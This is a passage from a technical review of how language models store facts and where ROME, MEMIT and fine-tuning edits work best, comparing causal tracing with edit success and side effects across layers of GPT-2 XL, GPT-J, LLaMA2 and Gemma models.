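To support the conjecture, they cite a 2021 study of BERT, an older language model, as finding that exchanging layers hardly changes a transformer's behaviour. Hase and colleagues cite the same study for nearly the opposite claim, that swapping layers arbitrarily does great damage. Both claims could be right if only neighbouring layers are interchangeable. That would fit a conjecture about a narrow range of layers better than one about a third of the model.

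### Testing the hypothesis with edits

If the middle-layer MLPs retrieve facts at the last subject token, that should also be a good place to insert a fact. Meng and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 XL by running ROME at each combination of layer and token position, with ROME reading its key from the token at that position. The last subject token was the best position, and there both generalisation and specificity peaked in the middle layers. Generalisation was highest at the 18th layer, close to the peak of the MLP traces.

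*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* sets ROME to edit layer 18 of GPT-2 XL and gives two reasons from causal tracing: the MLP effects are centred on that layer, and the transition in the cut-off experiment occurs there. Layers in the traces are numbered from 0, so the peak at 17 is probably layer 18 when counting from 1. Hase and colleagues also attribute the GPT-J default, layer 6 of 28 (counting from 1), to averaged tracing results. The default layer is 38% of the way through GPT-2 XL but only 21% of the way through GPT-J.

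On average, the same broad region of layers in GPT-2 XL does well on both tracing and editing. This does not mean that a fact whose trace peaks at layer 25 is best edited there, and Hase and colleagues later found that tracing does not predict edit success in this way.

Meng and colleagues also tried editing the attention that supposedly does the copying, using capped fine-tuning on the attention weights at layer 33, near the centre of the late attention effects. After an edit placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model completed the original prompt correctly. But when prompted with "What is the Eiffel Tower?", its output still described the tower as a symbol of France, while the ROME-edited model's output described it as the symbol of Rome. This fits the idea that late attention helps determine the next word and the middle MLPs hold the fact. However, the two edits differed in method and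 layer as well as in the part of the model changed, so the result can't be attributed to attention alone.

Fine-tuning the MLPs gives another reason for caution. For a baseline, Meng and colleagues tried plain fine-tuning of one down-projection at different depths on 50 CounterFact records. They chose layer 1 for GPT-2 XL and layer 21 for GPT-J because of specificity. If the location of a fact alone decided where to edit, two methods that change the same kind of matrix should work best at similar layers. They don't, so at least part of the reason ROME works best in the middle layers must be how ROME itself works.

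### How the model picks out one fact

The hypothesis explains little about how a model selects the one property the prompt requires from the many properties of the Space Needle. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied this in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 CounterFact prompts per model that the model had answered correctly. They blocked parts of a normal run and measured the effect. Their results suggest that recall has three steps.

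The model first adds information about the subject to the vector at the last subject token. Geva and colleagues showed this by multiplying the vector by the model's output matrix, as if to predict a word from it, and listing the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". They then measured what share of the 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share, the attributes rate, rose through the layers to nearly 50%. When the average of the subject's token embeddings was used instead, the rate was 4.1% in GPT-2 XL.

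Most of the enrichment depended on early MLPs. Zeroing the MLP outputs at the last subject token in ten consecutive early layers reduced the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88%. Doing the same to the attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

Meanwhile, information about the relation moves to the end of the prompt. To find out when, Geva and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens, over nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking the subject's tokens lowered it by up to 60%, and this drop came from blocking at higher layers. The last token therefore seems to receive information about the relation ("is in the city of") before information about the subject (the Space Needle).

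The final step is extraction, in which attention takes the required property from the subject's vector. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, at least one attention layer added to the last token a vector whose top-scoring word was the model's answer, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. In the subject's vector, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so attention did more than copy a finished answer. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of at least one attention head (one of the parallel units that make up a layer's attention) linked a token of the subject to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, these links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45.

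This account supports the earlier hypothesis that MLPs build up knowledge about the subject at its last token and that later attention brings it to the end of the prompt. However, it finds that early MLPs matter as well as middle ones, and that attention weights seem to hold some of the associations. An editor that changes only an MLP leaves those attention weights unchanged.

The 88% figure is less direct evidence for early MLPs than it seems. The attributes rate counts words connected with the subject, whether or not they answer the prompt. Removing early MLPs also changes the input to every later one, so the middle MLPs may fail to recognise the subject. Zhang and Nanda (2023) point out in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that GPT-2's first MLP has a large influence on the output whatever the task, so zeroing a range that includes it could damage far more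 than factual recall.

### How the set-up shapes the peak

Zhang and Nanda also examined causal tracing by recreating the GPT-2 XL experiment with 145 pairs of prompts from CounterFact. They compared noise with a gentler form of corruption that replaces the subject with a similar one of the same length, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, so that the model reads an ordinary sentence with a different answer. When they restored five MLPs at a time at the last subject token, the results showed a clear peak around layer 16 with noise but a barely noticeable one with replaced subjects. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

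Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise produces internal states that don't occur in training, and they have some evidence from a task in which GPT-2 Small had to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with the right name. In the clean run, the attention heads that copy the name gave "Mary" an average weight of 0.58. With noise, the weights on the two names were 0.26 and 0.21. When they swapped a name instead of adding noise, the heads kept their usual pattern with the roles of the names reversed. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that the results from noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks with GPT-J, replacement gave a sharper peak than noise did.

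The importance of the last subject token depends partly on how the effect is measured. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens. When they added noise to the subject, this ratio was 1.74 if they measured the probability of the right answer. It was 0.77 if they measured the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, so the total was larger at the middle subject tokens. When they replaced the subject with a different one, the ratios were 4.33 and 1.22.

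Restoring several layers at once also makes the peak larger. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt with noise and restored one MLP at a time, the peak at layer 15 was fairly weak. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the joint effect at the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. Restoring a window may keep corrupted information from building up between its layers, or the layers may perform a step together that none can do alone. Either way, a high value reflects the effect of the whole window and is weak evidence about the layer at its centre.

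Windows can also move the peak. In GPT-J, as Hase and colleagues explain, a ten-layer window plotted at layer 5 (counting from 1) covers layers 1 to 10. At layer 1, half of the window would lie before the start of the model, so the plotted value comes from layers 1 to 5 only. Suppose restoring layer 1 brings back 5 points, every other layer brings back 0.2, and the effects simply add up:

| Plotted layer | Layers restored | Effect |
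|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 5 | 5.8 points |
| 5 | 1 to 10 | 6.8 points |
| 6 | 2 to 11 | 2.0 points |

The curve peaks at layer 5 although layer 1 produces nearly all of the effect. Similarly, at the other end of the model, peaks collect at layer 24 instead of layer 28. When Hase and colleagues reduced the window for their 652 GPT-J facts, the peaks of the individual traces moved towards the first and last layers.

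This clipping cannot explain the peak in GPT-2 XL, because a window around layer 17 covers layers 13 to 22, well away from both ends of a 48-layer model. Clipping could affect GPT-J more, because ten layers are more than a third of its depth. Its default layer for ROME, layer 6, is next to the point where the clipped peaks collect. If the averaged traces behind that default used ten-layer windows, as Meng and colleagues' MLP traces did, they may have understated the importance of GPT-J's earliest layers.

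## Whether the place where a fact is found predicts the best place to edit it

When Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, the traces for many peaked outside layers 4 to 9 (of 28, counting from 1), the range that MEMIT edits, including at layers 1 to 3 and 16 to 20. ROME and MEMIT still edit such facts successfully. Hase and colleagues also found no relationship between how strong a fact's trace is at a given layer and how well an edit at that layer works. If a trace shows where the model stores a fact, and that is the right place to edit it, edits should work better for facts with a stronger trace at the edited layer.

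### Comparing traces and edits fact by fact

The 652 facts come from about a tenth of CounterFact. Hase and colleagues kept a fact if the right object appeared within the first 36 tokens that GPT-J generated after the prompt. They restored MLP outputs five layers at a time and recorded the largest effect at any token for each layer. To make facts comparable, they divided each effect by the drop in probability that the noise caused. For the Space Needle prompt, where the noise lowers the probability by 0.922, a restoration that raises it by 0.4 has a fractional effect of 0.43.

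They then edited every fact with ROME at each of the nine tested layers and compared the rewrite scores with the tracing effects. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation was −0.13, so facts with larger tracing effects at that layer were slightly harder to edit. At most other layers, the correlation was near zero.

The minus sign is probably not meaningful, and it is safer to conclude only that there was no positive relationship. ROME averages 99% at layer 6, so most facts have almost the same score and a few failures can determine the correlation. With the unscaled measures of Meng and colleagues, and the trace read only at the last subject token, the correlation was −0.006.

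Hase and colleagues also used regressions to predict the rewrite score of each edit. The layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the scores, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. Tracing therefore explained only about a fiftieth of the 5.3% of variance that the layer left unexplained.

### What the 94.7% consists of

The editor scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so it is odd that the 94.7% figure suggests the choice of layer matters a great deal. The regression's error can be used to estimate how much the last layer contributes to that figure.

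The layer-only regression has a root mean squared error of 0.073. Its square, 0.0053, is the 5.3% of the variance that the regression leaves unexplained, so the total variance is about 0.10. The average scores of the other eight layers all lie between 0.96 and 1, so the variance among them cannot exceed $0.02^2 = 0.0004$, or 0.4% of the total. More than 94 of the 94.7 percentage points of variance that the layer explains therefore come from the difference between layer 28 and the other eight.

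If all nine layers have equal weight in the regression, a difference of $d$ between the average at layer 28 and the average elsewhere produces a variance of

$$\frac{1}{9}\cdot\frac{8}{9}\cdot d^2$$

Setting this to 0.095 gives $d \approx 0.98$, so ROME's average score at layer 28 must have been close to zero. That fits the explanation that no later attention is left to carry the edit.

ROME edits GPT-J about equally successfully at every layer except the last, where it does worse. This also weakens the main test of tracing, because edit success varies too little among the other layers for even a perfect method of locating facts to predict it.

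Paraphrase generalisation is a better test because its scores vary more within each layer. The layer alone accounted for 27.9% of the variance in ROME's paraphrase scores, tracing alone for 0.1%, and both together for 30.3%. For specificity, the layer alone accounted for 1.1% and both together for 1.5%. Tracing therefore adds little even when the layer leaves most of the variance unexplained. The small gain may not mean that stronger traces go with better edits, since the regression would also improve if they went with worse ones. The relationship was somewhat negative at most layers for the average of edit success, paraphrase generalisation and specificity.

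### Five versions of the editing problem

Inserting a falsehood is a different task from recalling a truth, so tracing might predict some other kind of edit. Hase and colleagues tried five tasks, which they illustrate with the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in":

- Error injection is the usual task and raises the probability of a false object, such as "Sweden".
- Tracing reversal raises the probability of whatever the model answers when noise garbles the university's name.
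- Fact erasure lowers the probability of "Spain".
- Fact amplification raises the probability of "Spain" further.
- Fact forcing raises the probability of "Spain" when noise garbles the name, which is the same input and goal as in causal tracing.

The experiments used four editors: ROME, MEMIT over five layers, capped fine-tuning of one layer, and capped fine-tuning of five layers. The five-layer edits could cover exactly the layers that tracing had restored. In the table, the first number is the percentage of variance in edit success that the layer explains, and the second is the additional percentage that tracing explains.

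| Task | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning, one layer | Fine-tuning, five layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | 94.7 + 0.1 | 67.7 + 0.1 | 75.6 + 0.2 | 77.5 + 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | 29.4 + 1.5 | 21.2 + 0.6 | 6.7 + 0.0 | 75.1 + 0.1 |
| Fact erasure | 85.7 + 0.0 | 92.5 + 0.0 | 64.3 + 0.3 | 69.8 + 0.2 |
| Fact amplification | 88.0 + 0.0 | 90.5 + 0.1 | 38.3 + 1.0 | 42.4 + 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | 42.2 + 0.3 | 34.5 + 0.9 | 69.7 + 2.7 | 63.4 + 3.2 |

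Tracing added at most 0.3 points for erasure. This is perhaps the most surprising result, because knowing where a fact is should help most with removing it.

The largest gain, 3.2 points, was for fact forcing with fine-tuning. In that task, tracing alone accounted for about 10% of the variance, but most of this overlapped with what the layer already explained. Hase and colleagues attribute the gain to the garbled input, since results on the other tasks rule out the choice of target and the direction of the change as explanations. But fact forcing has little practical use, because people don't edit models to answer questions about garbled names.

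### Other models, data and ways of locating facts

Hase and colleagues found similar results when they changed the model or the dataset. In GPT-2 XL, they edited 14 of the 48 layers and repeated only the error injection and fact forcing experiments. Tracing explained at most about two percentage points more of the variance in edit success than the layer alone. On zsRE, with ROME and GPT-J, the layer accounted for 79.5% of the variance and tracing for 4.2%.

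They also tried the opposite of tracing. They set the MLP outputs at the subject's tokens to zero over five layers of a normal run and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. The size of the drop did not predict edit success either.

One objection is that every layer may hold a piece of every fact, so that any edit reaches part of it. To test this, Hase and colleagues selected 74 facts with concentrated traces, in which at most three layers besides the peak had at least half the peak's effect. For these facts, the edited layer alone accounted for 92.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing results raised this to 92.9%.

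The 74 selected facts may include few of the clearest cases, which are facts that depend on a single layer in the middle of the model. With five-layer windows, a fact that depended on layer 12 alone would show the same effect at layers 10 to 14, if effects simply add up. That fact would be excluded, because the selection allowed at most three such layers besides the peak and it would have four.

Hase and colleagues acknowledge that both datasets consist of short English prompts about simple relations, that neither model has more than 6 billion parameters, and that the results may not extend to other ways of locating or editing facts.

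### How an edit can override the other layers

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what earlier and later layers contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." On this view, an edit can work at any layer the model could use to store the fact, even if tracing shows that the model uses a different one. They offer this as a hypothesis and leave the testing to others.

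ROME could plausibly override "Seattle" by editing a layer that didn't supply it, because its search for a new value doesn't require the edited layer to be the source.

Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) give an example in *KnowledgeDebugger* that fits this account, though it covers only one prompt. They used ROME at layer 17 of GPT-2 XL to change Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany, then checked the residual stream's top word at each layer. In the unedited model, "South" became the top word only at layer 42. After the edit, "Germany" was the top word from layer 24. If the edit had only replaced the stored birthplace, the new answer should have emerged at about the same layer as the old one.

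*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a more detailed mechanism. The down-projection in GPT-2 XL turns 6,400 dimensions into 1,600, so at least 4,800 dimensions of its input have no effect on its output. Activations along these dimensions can still differ from one subject to another. Other directions, which Makelov and colleagues call dormant, would change the output if the activations along them changed, but those activations are normally the same for both subjects.

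Suppose an MLP's vector has just two coordinates, the first ignored and the second dormant. The Colosseum gives $(1, 0)$ and the Eiffel Tower $(-1, 0)$, so the MLP's output is the same for both. Now take the diagonal direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and give the Eiffel Tower's vector the Colosseum's value along it:

$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

The dormant coordinate was 0 for both buildings, but it is now 1. The MLP now affects the answer through a route that neither prompt used.

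Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in experiments on factual recall. When they copied one subject's value along a single direction into the model's run on another subject, the model often gave the first subject's answer. The effect disappeared when they removed the ignored part of the direction, and copying the MLP's entire vector did almost nothing. The MLP was therefore not supplying the difference between the two answers.

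They also found that in a wide range of middle layers of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to such an intervention along one direction. Conversely, wherever a misleading direction exists, some rank-one edit has the same effect at the edited token. An MLP can therefore carry an edit even if it didn't store the fact, as long as its input distinguishes the subject. This explains how ROME could succeed at layers with a weak trace, but it does not show that every successful edit works this way.

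### Whether a successful edit confirms a location

Researchers often argue in the other direction too, editing a promising component and treating the expected change in behaviour as evidence that they found the right place. Meng and colleagues supported their hypothesis about middle MLPs partly this way. Hase and colleagues object that such a test doesn't show whether editing elsewhere would have worked equally well.

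Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show how the argument can fail for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. Following an earlier method, they trained a small classifier on each head's output to separate true answers from false ones, and selected the 16 heads where this worked best. They then pushed the outputs of those heads towards the average for true answers. This made the model's answers more truthful, and editing these heads worked much better than editing random sets of 16.

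The selected heads lost their advantage when Wang and Veitch used a stronger edit, training the change directly on pairs of true and false answers. Editing the selected heads this way worked about as well as training all the heads, but editing the random heads that had failed before now often worked just as well. The success at the selected heads is therefore not strong evidence that truthfulness resides there. When Wang and Veitch edited one head at a time, 5 of the 24 they sampled matched the full training, and none of the five had stood out in the original search.

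The first edit favoured the selected heads because the search and the edit used the same statistics, so a head that separated true and false answers poorly also gave a poor direction for the edit. Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that a component encodes the behaviour.

The experiment changed attention heads to influence a broad behaviour, so it doesn't show where MLPs store facts. But it suggests caution when comparing layers. One layer can look better than another because it suits a particular editor, and the difference may shrink with an editor that makes fuller use of both layers. The selected heads did keep a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which are scored on the probabilities of given answers rather than on what the model writes.

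### What the average trace can still show

Hase and colleagues' results rule out using traces to rank layers for each fact, at least in the models they tested. Averaging traces over many facts could still identify a region where edits generally work. Hase and colleagues also credit tracing with drawing attention to the last subject token.

Tracing the same fact can give a different peak layer when the prompt is reworded. Benz and colleagues traced rewordings in GPT-2 XL and found peaks at layers 16, 12 and 20 for the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, and at layers 18 and 14 for the Space Needle being in Seattle. In these few examples, the peak layer varies but stays within the same region. For the Musk prompt, the trace peaked at layer 7, and editing there gave similar results to editing at the default layer, 17.

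Chun and Hur, in *Comparative Analysis of Techniques for Locating Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, compared causal tracing and integrated gradients as ways of choosing layers in GPT-2 XL. Integrated gradients scores a neuron by how much the right answer's probability changes as the neuron's activation rises from zero to its normal value. On average over 500 prompts, causal tracing pointed to the middle layers and integrated gradients to the first few. They then edited zsRE facts at both places.

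| Editor | Layers | Chosen by | Edit success | Specificity | Portability | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 17 | Tracing | 99.88 | 67.83 | 35.04 | 577.19 |
| ROME | 1 | Gradients | 65.58 | 56.91 | 27.23 | 493.46 |
| MEMIT | 13–17 | Tracing | 64.35 | 81.89 | 32.12 | 593.56 |
| MEMIT | 1–5 | Gradients | 48.31 | 87.98 | 31.65 | 596.52 |

For ROME, the traced layer was better on every measure. Chun and Hur conclude that choosing layers with integrated gradients better preserves unrelated knowledge, but only the MEMIT results support this. ROME's specificity was almost 11 points lower at layer 1 than at the traced layer.

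The comparison shows that layer 17 is a good choice and layer 1 a poor one. It doesn't show that tracing found the best layer, because Chun and Hur tested no other single layer, and layer 10 or 25 might have done as well. Layer 1 scored low, whereas ROME succeeded at GPT-J's first layer, so an early layer that works in one model may fail in another. However, the datasets and scoring also differ, and if Chun and Hur count from 0, their layer 1 is the second layer.

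In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) traced two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, and two ordinary models of matching size, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Masked diffusion models start with an answer made of blanks and fill them in over several steps, and every token can attend to those before and after it. In all four models, the MLP effects at the last subject token were concentrated in the early-to-middle layers. Park and Jo then used an adapted MEMIT to edit 500 CounterFact facts at once, trying different ranges of layers.

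In the diffusion models, edits succeeded across a broad range of layers, but edit success and paraphrase generalisation were highest in the early-to-middle layers. This range overlapped with the traced one but did not match it exactly, so Park and Jo chose the layers for their later experiments by measuring the edits directly. Their result supports using the average trace as a rough starting point and checking it with real edits.

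Two papers on multimodal models report some benefit from tracing. According to *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), layers and word positions with higher average tracing effects also gave better and more specific edits. This is a claim about averages, and part of it concerns which word to edit rather than which layer. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares three ways of choosing layers for a learned editor in a version of Gemma3. Edit success was 94.77 at the last three layers, 95.22 at the traced layers and 96.00 with layers chosen separately for each input. Choosing layers for each input had no clear overall advantage, because it also gave the lowest paraphrase generalisation, 91.09 against 93.33 for the traced layers.

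Averaged tracing is still in use. *Moir* (2026) traced 100 CounterFact prompts in each of six models and used MEMIT to edit the neighbouring layers with the largest combined effect. In Qwen3, the peak moved from layer 8 in the base model to layer 14 after instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. The best layers to edit may have moved too, but the trace alone cannot establish that.

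### Locating the lookup instead of the output

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, but they dispute that locating facts is useless in general. They argue that tracing favours the components that extract and format a fact over the MLPs that look it up, because tracing measures effects on the final answer. Editing the extraction step could change the answer to one kind of question but leave the old fact available to others.

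They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. In one task, they edited which sport the model associates with each of 16 or 64 athletes. To find the lookup layers, they trained classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the model's internal vectors, and selected the MLPs in the layers where accuracy rose sharply. CounterFact has too many possible answers for such classifiers, so for that dataset they first identified the components that pass the answer to the output, then selected the MLPs that contribute most through those components. They fine-tuned only the selected components and kept the number of trainable weights equal across the lookup, tracing and random selections.

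The difference appeared when the models, trained on sentences to complete, answered multiple-choice questions about the same athletes. Models edited at the lookup MLPs chose the new sport more often than the other models, by a margin of more than 40%. On CounterFact, these edits also carried over best to multiple-choice questions and paraphrases. Edits at components chosen by tracing often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model.

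Guo and colleagues also tried to bring the old facts back. They retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the old answers after edits based on causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs. In the models edited by tracing, classifiers could still identify the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly.

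The two findings are compatible because the studies tested different things. Hase and colleagues asked whether a fact's own trace predicts how well a small edit works at each layer, while Guo and colleagues selected one set of MLPs for a whole group of facts and measured how thoroughly fine-tuning replaced those facts. The advantage of editing the lookup MLPs also depended on the task. When Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player to golf, most ways of choosing components performed about equally, and the lookup MLPs were only slightly better on multiple-choice questions.

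## How success, generalisation and side effects change from early to late layers

The layer where edits succeed most often is rarely the one where they do the least damage. Datta and colleagues tested the same edits at every layer of three models, using five datasets. They made each edit separately with r-ROME, the revised version of ROME. In GPT-2 XL, edit success peaked between layers 15 and 19, while specificity peaked at layer 47, the last of the model's 48 layers.

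The table gives the best layer for each measure, with its score out of 100 in brackets. Layer numbers start at 0. LLaMA2-7B has 32 layers and Gemma3-12B has 48. A dash means the dataset has no test for that measure.

| Measure | Model | zsRE | CounterFact | WikiBio | WikiCounterfact | WikiRecent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | GPT-2 XL | 19 (99.93) | 18 (98.71) | 19 (82.56) | 15 (95.37) | 17 (98.87) |
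| | LLaMA2-7B | 10 (96.67) | 4 (99.95) | 13 (99.12) | 12 (99.22) | 19 (97.92) |
| | Gemma3-12B | 18 (97.63) | 35 (100.00) | 13 (85.38) | 13 (94.15) | 19 (97.89) |
| Paraphrase generalisation | GPT-2 XL | 17 (88.38) | 18 (80.34) | – | – | – |
| | LLaMA2-7B | 6 (91.76) | 15 (81.96) | – | – | – |
| | Gemma3-12B | 40 (92.94) | 40 (93.53) | – | – | – |
| Specificity | GPT-2 XL | 47 (99.59) | 47 (99.68) | 47 (99.64) | 47 (99.65) | 47 (99.77) |
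| | LLaMA2-7B | 3 (99.27) | 2 (97.47) | 23 (84.36) | 30 (74.02) | 24 (70.16) |
| | Gemma3-12B | 11 (97.95) | 0 (93.05) | 15 (84.76) | 46 (74.11) | 46 (70.05) |
| Portability | GPT-2 XL | 29 (48.44) | 15 (44.50) | – | 1 (30.32) | 19 (33.02) |
| | LLaMA2-7B | 12 (59.93) | 3 (54.76) | – | 16 (61.99) | 16 (58.39) |
| | Gemma3-12B | 22 (54.80) | 0 (43.70) | – | 42 (66.98) | 23 (61.03) |
| Fluency | GPT-2 XL | – | – | 6 (89.27) | 46 (91.57) | 13 (90.95) |
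| | LLaMA2-7B | – | – | 6 (85.97) | 3 (88.37) | 4 (88.00) |
| | Gemma3-12B | – | – | 35 (71.80) | 32 (59.73) | 32 (60.31) |

The results for GPT-2 XL fit the case for editing middle layers well. Its five peaks for edit success lie within five layers of each other, around ROME's default layer (17 when counting from 0). The other two models fit less well because their peaks are more spread out, ranging from layer 4 to layer 19 in LLaMA2-7B and from layer 13 to layer 35 in Gemma3-12B.

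### Flat peaks

Many of these peaks are so flat that the exact layer matters little. Datta and colleagues also chose a layer using about a tenth of each dataset and then scored it on the rest, which often gives a score at a second layer for the same model and dataset. For LLaMA2-7B on WikiCounterfact, edit success was 98.88 at layer 3 and 99.22 at layer 12. For Gemma3-12B on CounterFact, it was 99.41 at layer 8 and 100 at layer 35.

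Some of the differences between layers could easily be due to chance. On WikiRecent, LLaMA2-7B scored 97.83 at layer 12 and 97.92 at layer 19. The scores of individual edits at layer 19 have a standard deviation of 9.1 points, and the test set has about 1,080 edits, so the standard error of the average is about 0.3 points, three times the gap between the two layers. Picking the layer with the highest of 32 noisy averages also tends to overstate that layer's true score.

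Some curves are less flat, such as Gemma3-12B's on zsRE, where the score fell from 97.63 at layer 18 to 93.28 at layer 27. In GPT-2 XL, neighbouring layers score almost the same, but the peaks occur at similar layers across datasets. That agreement is better evidence for a good region than any single peak.

The scoring probably also flattens the curves. Datta and colleagues used teacher forcing and measured the share of target tokens that the model predicted correctly, so an edited model can get the first word wrong and still receive most of the score.

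### Why a failed edit can score highest on specificity

Specificity measures how little an edit changes the model's behaviour elsewhere, so an edit with almost no effect can score high. Datta and colleagues compare the edited model's predictions with the original model's on prompts outside the scope of the edit. Their score is the percentage of token positions where the two agree, so an unedited model scores 100.

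Other papers define the score differently, but it is always hard for an edited model to score higher than an unedited one. Park and Jo, for example, require the model to generate the true object, so their score also depends on how many of the neighbouring facts the model knew before the edit.

ROME barely works at the last layer because no later attention can carry the change to the end of the prompt. The same limitation applies to r-ROME, so the scores of 99.6 to 99.8 at GPT-2 XL's layer 47 probably reflect failed edits.

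The last layer looks more attractive when the specificity test is harder. In GPT-2 XL, editing the layer that causal tracing selects gave a specificity of 96.08 on zsRE and 61.24 on WikiRecent. Editing layer 47, the last layer, would raise specificity by only 3.5 points on zsRE but by 38.5 points on WikiRecent, although the edits would hardly work any more.

The same trade-off appears even when the layer stays fixed. In *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024) used MEMIT to write 1,024 CounterFact facts at once into layer 1 of Llama-3-8B (counting from 0). They varied $\lambda$, the weight MEMIT gives to preserving the edited matrix's old outputs.

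| $\lambda$ | Edit success | Paraphrase generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 97.71 | 92.70 | 73.19 |
| 100,000 | 88.04 | 81.74 | 80.15 |
| 500,000 | 43.60 | 39.79 | 87.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 33.15 | 31.18 | 87.64 |

Specificity rose by more than 14 points while edit success fell to a third. If these four rows had come from different layers, the layer in the last row might have looked like an especially precise place to edit.

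A fairer comparison would tune the edits to succeed equally often at every layer before comparing side effects. Hase and colleagues came fairly close to this with ROME on GPT-J, because edit success was almost equally high at all the layers they tested except the last. However, they tuned each editor's settings at layer 6 (counting from 1) and used the same settings at every layer, so another layer might have done better with its own settings.

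In LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B, the latest specificity peaks are at layers 30 and 46, one layer before the last, with scores between 70 and 74. If the explanation for GPT-2 XL also applied to these models, last-layer edits would do almost nothing, and specificity should have peaked at layers 31 and 47 with scores near 100. Perhaps the sweeps left out the last layer, or perhaps edits there did damage that the explanation doesn't account for.

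### Damage to other subjects and to the same subject

In LLaMA2-7B, specificity peaks at layers 2 and 3 on two of the datasets and at layers 23 to 30 on the other three. The datasets test different kinds of side effect. zsRE and CounterFact use questions about other subjects. The three Wiki datasets use "relation-specificity" prompts, which are about other properties of the edited subject. WikiCounterfact and WikiRecent also include prompts to test whether the model can still give other valid answers to the same question.

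Editing early layers best preserved other subjects, while editing later layers best preserved the edited subject's other properties. The pattern was similar but weaker in Gemma3-12B, where preservation peaked at layers 0 and 11 for other subjects and at layers 15, 46 and 46 for the same subject.

ROME's design may explain why side effects vary by layer. If the keys of different subjects overlap more in late layers, as Hu and colleagues believe, late edits are more likely to affect other subjects. But a late edit leaves fewer layers to spread the change to the edited subject's other properties.

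This is an inference from a few peaks, and some of them are weak. On zsRE, LLaMA2-7B's specificity was 98.95 at layer 23, only 0.3 points below the peak at layer 3. The datasets also differ in more than their specificity prompts; for example, the targets in WikiBio are whole biographical sentences.

The scores differ more clearly in size. In LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B, the best layer for leaving other subjects unchanged scored between 93 and 99. The best layer for leaving other facts about the same subject unchanged scored between 70 and 85, so even at that layer the edit changed 15% to 30% of the predicted tokens. Someone who tests an edit only on unrelated questions would miss most of these changes.

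The test that Hase and colleagues ran on GPT-J, using texts that the unedited model wrote after "{subject} is a", measures damage to the edited subject more directly. They scored the rise in the model's perplexity on five such texts after each edit. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so it rises when the edited model finds the old description less plausible. If $\Delta$ is the rise, their essence score is

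$$1 - \frac{\min(\max(\Delta, 0),\, 5)}{5}$$

An edit that raises the perplexity from 4 to 6 scores 0.6, and one that raises it by 5 or more scores 0. With all four editors, later layers generally scored better on this measure but mostly worse on the others.

A failed edit would also get a high essence score, which is probably why ROME scores high at layer 28 (the last, counting from 1). But failed edits can't explain an improvement between, say, layers 5 and 25, because ROME's edits succeeded throughout that range. So in GPT-J, later edits do seem to leave more of the subject's description intact.

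The essence score probably overstates how well ROME preserves a subject's other properties, because ROME's penalty against essence drift uses a prompt of the same form. ROME could do more damage to properties that the sampled texts leave out.

In GPT-J, the choice of layer made almost no difference for other subjects. The table gives the percentage of variance in each score that the layer explains in Hase and colleagues' regressions.

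| Editor | Edit success | Paraphrase generalisation | Specificity | Plain average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 94.7 | 27.9 | 1.1 | 62.0 |
| MEMIT, five layers | 67.7 | 24.6 | 0.4 | 52.5 |
| Capped fine-tuning, one layer | 75.6 | 6.1 | 0.5 | 64.2 |
| Capped fine-tuning, five layers | 77.5 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 66.3 |

These shares measure how much the layer matters compared with everything else that differs between edits, but not which layers are better. Nearly all of the 94.7% for ROME's edit success comes from its failure at the last layer. The 1.1% for specificity is informative because the tested layers include that last layer, where ROME changes almost nothing, and even there specificity did not differ much from the other layers.

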